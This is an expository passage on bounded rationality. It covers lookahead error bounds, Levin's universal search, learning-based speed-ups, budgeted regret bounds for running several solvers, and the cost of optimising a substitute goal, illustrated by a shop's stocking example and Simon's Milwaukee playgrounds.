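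If the agent finds no certain win, it can look a fixed number of steps ahead and estimate the value of the situations it would reach. Suppose each reward counts for 10 per cent less with every step of delay, and the estimates are wrong by at most 10. With a horizon of n steps, these errors change the calculated value of an action by at most 10 · 0.9^n. The agent may overrate the action it chooses and underrate the best one, so a single decision loses at most twice this amount, which is 2.4 for a horizon of 20 steps and 0.1 for 50. With two actions per step, however, the longer horizon has about 10^15 sequences to check instead of about a million. If later rewards count as much as early ones, the possible loss doesn't shrink as the horizon grows.

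### Searching through all programs

For problems whose answers are easy to check, one method competes with every possible solver. Leonid Levin's *universal search* runs all programs side by side. A program of l bits gets a share 2^(−l) of the processor time, and the search stops as soon as the output of some program passes the check. If program A is the best solver for the problem and takes time T_A, universal search takes at most

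2^(length of A in bits) · T_A

The factor depends on the length of A but not on the size of the problem. If the time A takes grows as the square of the problem size, so does the time for universal search. The search time therefore grows no faster than the best solver's, even if nobody knows what that solver is.

The constant can be enormous. If the best solver runs in a millisecond and is 20 bits long, the search takes at most about 17 minutes. If the solver is 100 bits long, the search could take up to about 4 × 10^19 years. Few useful programs are as short as 100 bits, which is less than 13 characters of ordinary text.

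Learning can reduce this factor. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, build on Solomonoff's observation that an agent can describe a new solver more briefly by reusing parts of earlier ones. Each bit saved halves the search. If experience supplies 70 of the 100 bits, the time limit falls from 4 × 10^19 years to about 12 days. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that past data and the solution share.

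Achille and Soatto also prove that the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed K(q), the length of the shortest program for the process q that generates the tasks. Old and new tasks are related only through this process, so they can't share more information than it contains. A process with a 10-bit program allows a speed-up of at most about 1,000. They conclude that learning saves the most time when the source of the tasks is complex, whereas most learning theory treats simplicity as an advantage.

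This limit probably understates what a bounded learner can gain, because K(q) doesn't include the time the program takes to run. Memorised shortcuts, like those for gliders in the Game of Life, can let it skip a long simulation even if the rule is short. The results also describe the best possible use of data, and no program can calculate their quantities exactly. They still show why accuracy alone is a poor measure of learning on problems with checkable answers. An agent with unlimited time can solve any such problem by trying every answer, without learning anything.

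### Running several solvers

A more practical approach is to fix a list of solvers and run a few of them on each problem. Orton's thesis includes work with Damon Falck on how much each additional solver helps. *Trading Off Resource Budgets for Improved Regret Bounds* (Falck and Orton, 2022) considers an agent that has N solvers and can run B of them on each of T problems. Each solver has a loss between 0 and 1, and the agent incurs only the lowest loss among the solvers it ran. Falck and Orton measure regret against the single solver that turns out to be best over all the problems.

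Their algorithm keeps a running total of each solver's costs. Before each problem it subtracts a random amount from every total, then runs the B solvers with the lowest results. The regret is at most

2 · T^(1/(B+1)) · (1 + ln N)^(B/(B+1))

For 100 solvers and 10,000 problems, the bound falls quickly as the budget grows.

| Solvers run on each problem | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 474 |
| 2 | 136 |
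| 4 | 50 |
| 9 | 24 |

The algorithm adds regret only when a solver outside the chosen B takes the lead, and to do that, the solver must overtake all B chosen ones at once. The random amounts make this unlikely, and choosing more solvers makes it even less likely. If B grows in proportion to ln T, the regret no longer grows with the number of problems.

The randomness is essential. If an adversary can predict which nine of the 100 solvers the agent will run, it can give those nine a loss of 1 and the rest a loss of 0. The agent's total loss is then 10,000, while the best single solver's is at most 900.

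The figures in the table assume that the agent finds out afterwards how every solver would have done. In practice it may have to run them all, which would defeat the purpose of a budget. Falck and Orton also prove a bound for an agent that sees only how well the solvers it ran did. It can estimate the others by running one extra solver, picked at random, on each problem. With 100 solvers the estimates can be as large as 100, and for a budget of nine the bound grows by a factor of about 60. The comparison is also with one fixed solver, not with the best team of nine. Falck and Orton leave open how close their algorithm is to the best possible one, because their lower bounds on regret are much smaller than their upper bounds.

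### When the substitute misses the goal

An agent can solve a substitute problem perfectly and still do badly at the original one. Simon describes a method for planning a factory's production and stocks, which assumes that all costs are quadratic. Planners then need to know only the average of future sales, and a simple linear formula gives the best decision. That decision is optimal for the simplified problem but may not be for the real factory.

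Suppose a shop uses the simplest quadratic cost, the square of the difference between stock and demand, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The best stock is then the average demand, 50. But if each unsold item really costs 1 and each missed sale costs 9, the best stock is 90, with an expected cost of 45, compared with 125 for a stock of 50. Better data on average demand or a faster computer wouldn't help, because the shop has already solved the substitute problem exactly. If unsold items and missed sales cost the same, 50 would be the right answer to both problems.

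The loss has a limit if the substitute gives every option nearly the right value. Suppose it is never wrong by more than δ, and the agent's choice is within η of the best according to the substitute. The agent then loses at most

2δ + η

in the original problem. The substitute may overrate the agent's choice by δ and underrate the best option by the same amount, which accounts for the factor of 2. Russell and Subramanian prove a bound of this form for agents that learn their decision rules from experience. If each rule is within 0.05 of the best rule with the same running time, and the agent's estimate of each rule's quality is within 0.02 of the truth, the agent loses at most 0.09 compared with the bounded-optimal program.

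A scoring rule with a small average error can still lead an agent to a bad choice. Suppose the rule is right about all but 100 of a million options, but gives those 100 the highest scores even though they are worthless. An agent that scores all million options will choose a worthless one, while an agent that scores 299 random options and takes the best has only a 3 per cent chance of doing so. Satisficing can therefore be safer than a full search, even for an agent with enough computation to search every option.

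An agent doesn't need to know δ if it can check answers against the original goal. Universal search relies on such a check, and the shop could test a stock of 50 against its real costs for a few weeks. Sometimes no check is available, as in the case of Milwaukee's playgrounds, which Simon studied as a student in the 1930s. The school board and the public works department managed them jointly, and the heads of the two agencies agreed on the playgrounds' purpose but argued constantly about money. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city and wanted to spend more on maintenance, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place for children to play with adult guidance and wanted more supervisors. Each had replaced the shared goal with a more manageable one. Neither could calculate how much this set back the shared goal, because nobody could measure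 how much either kind of spending contributed to it.
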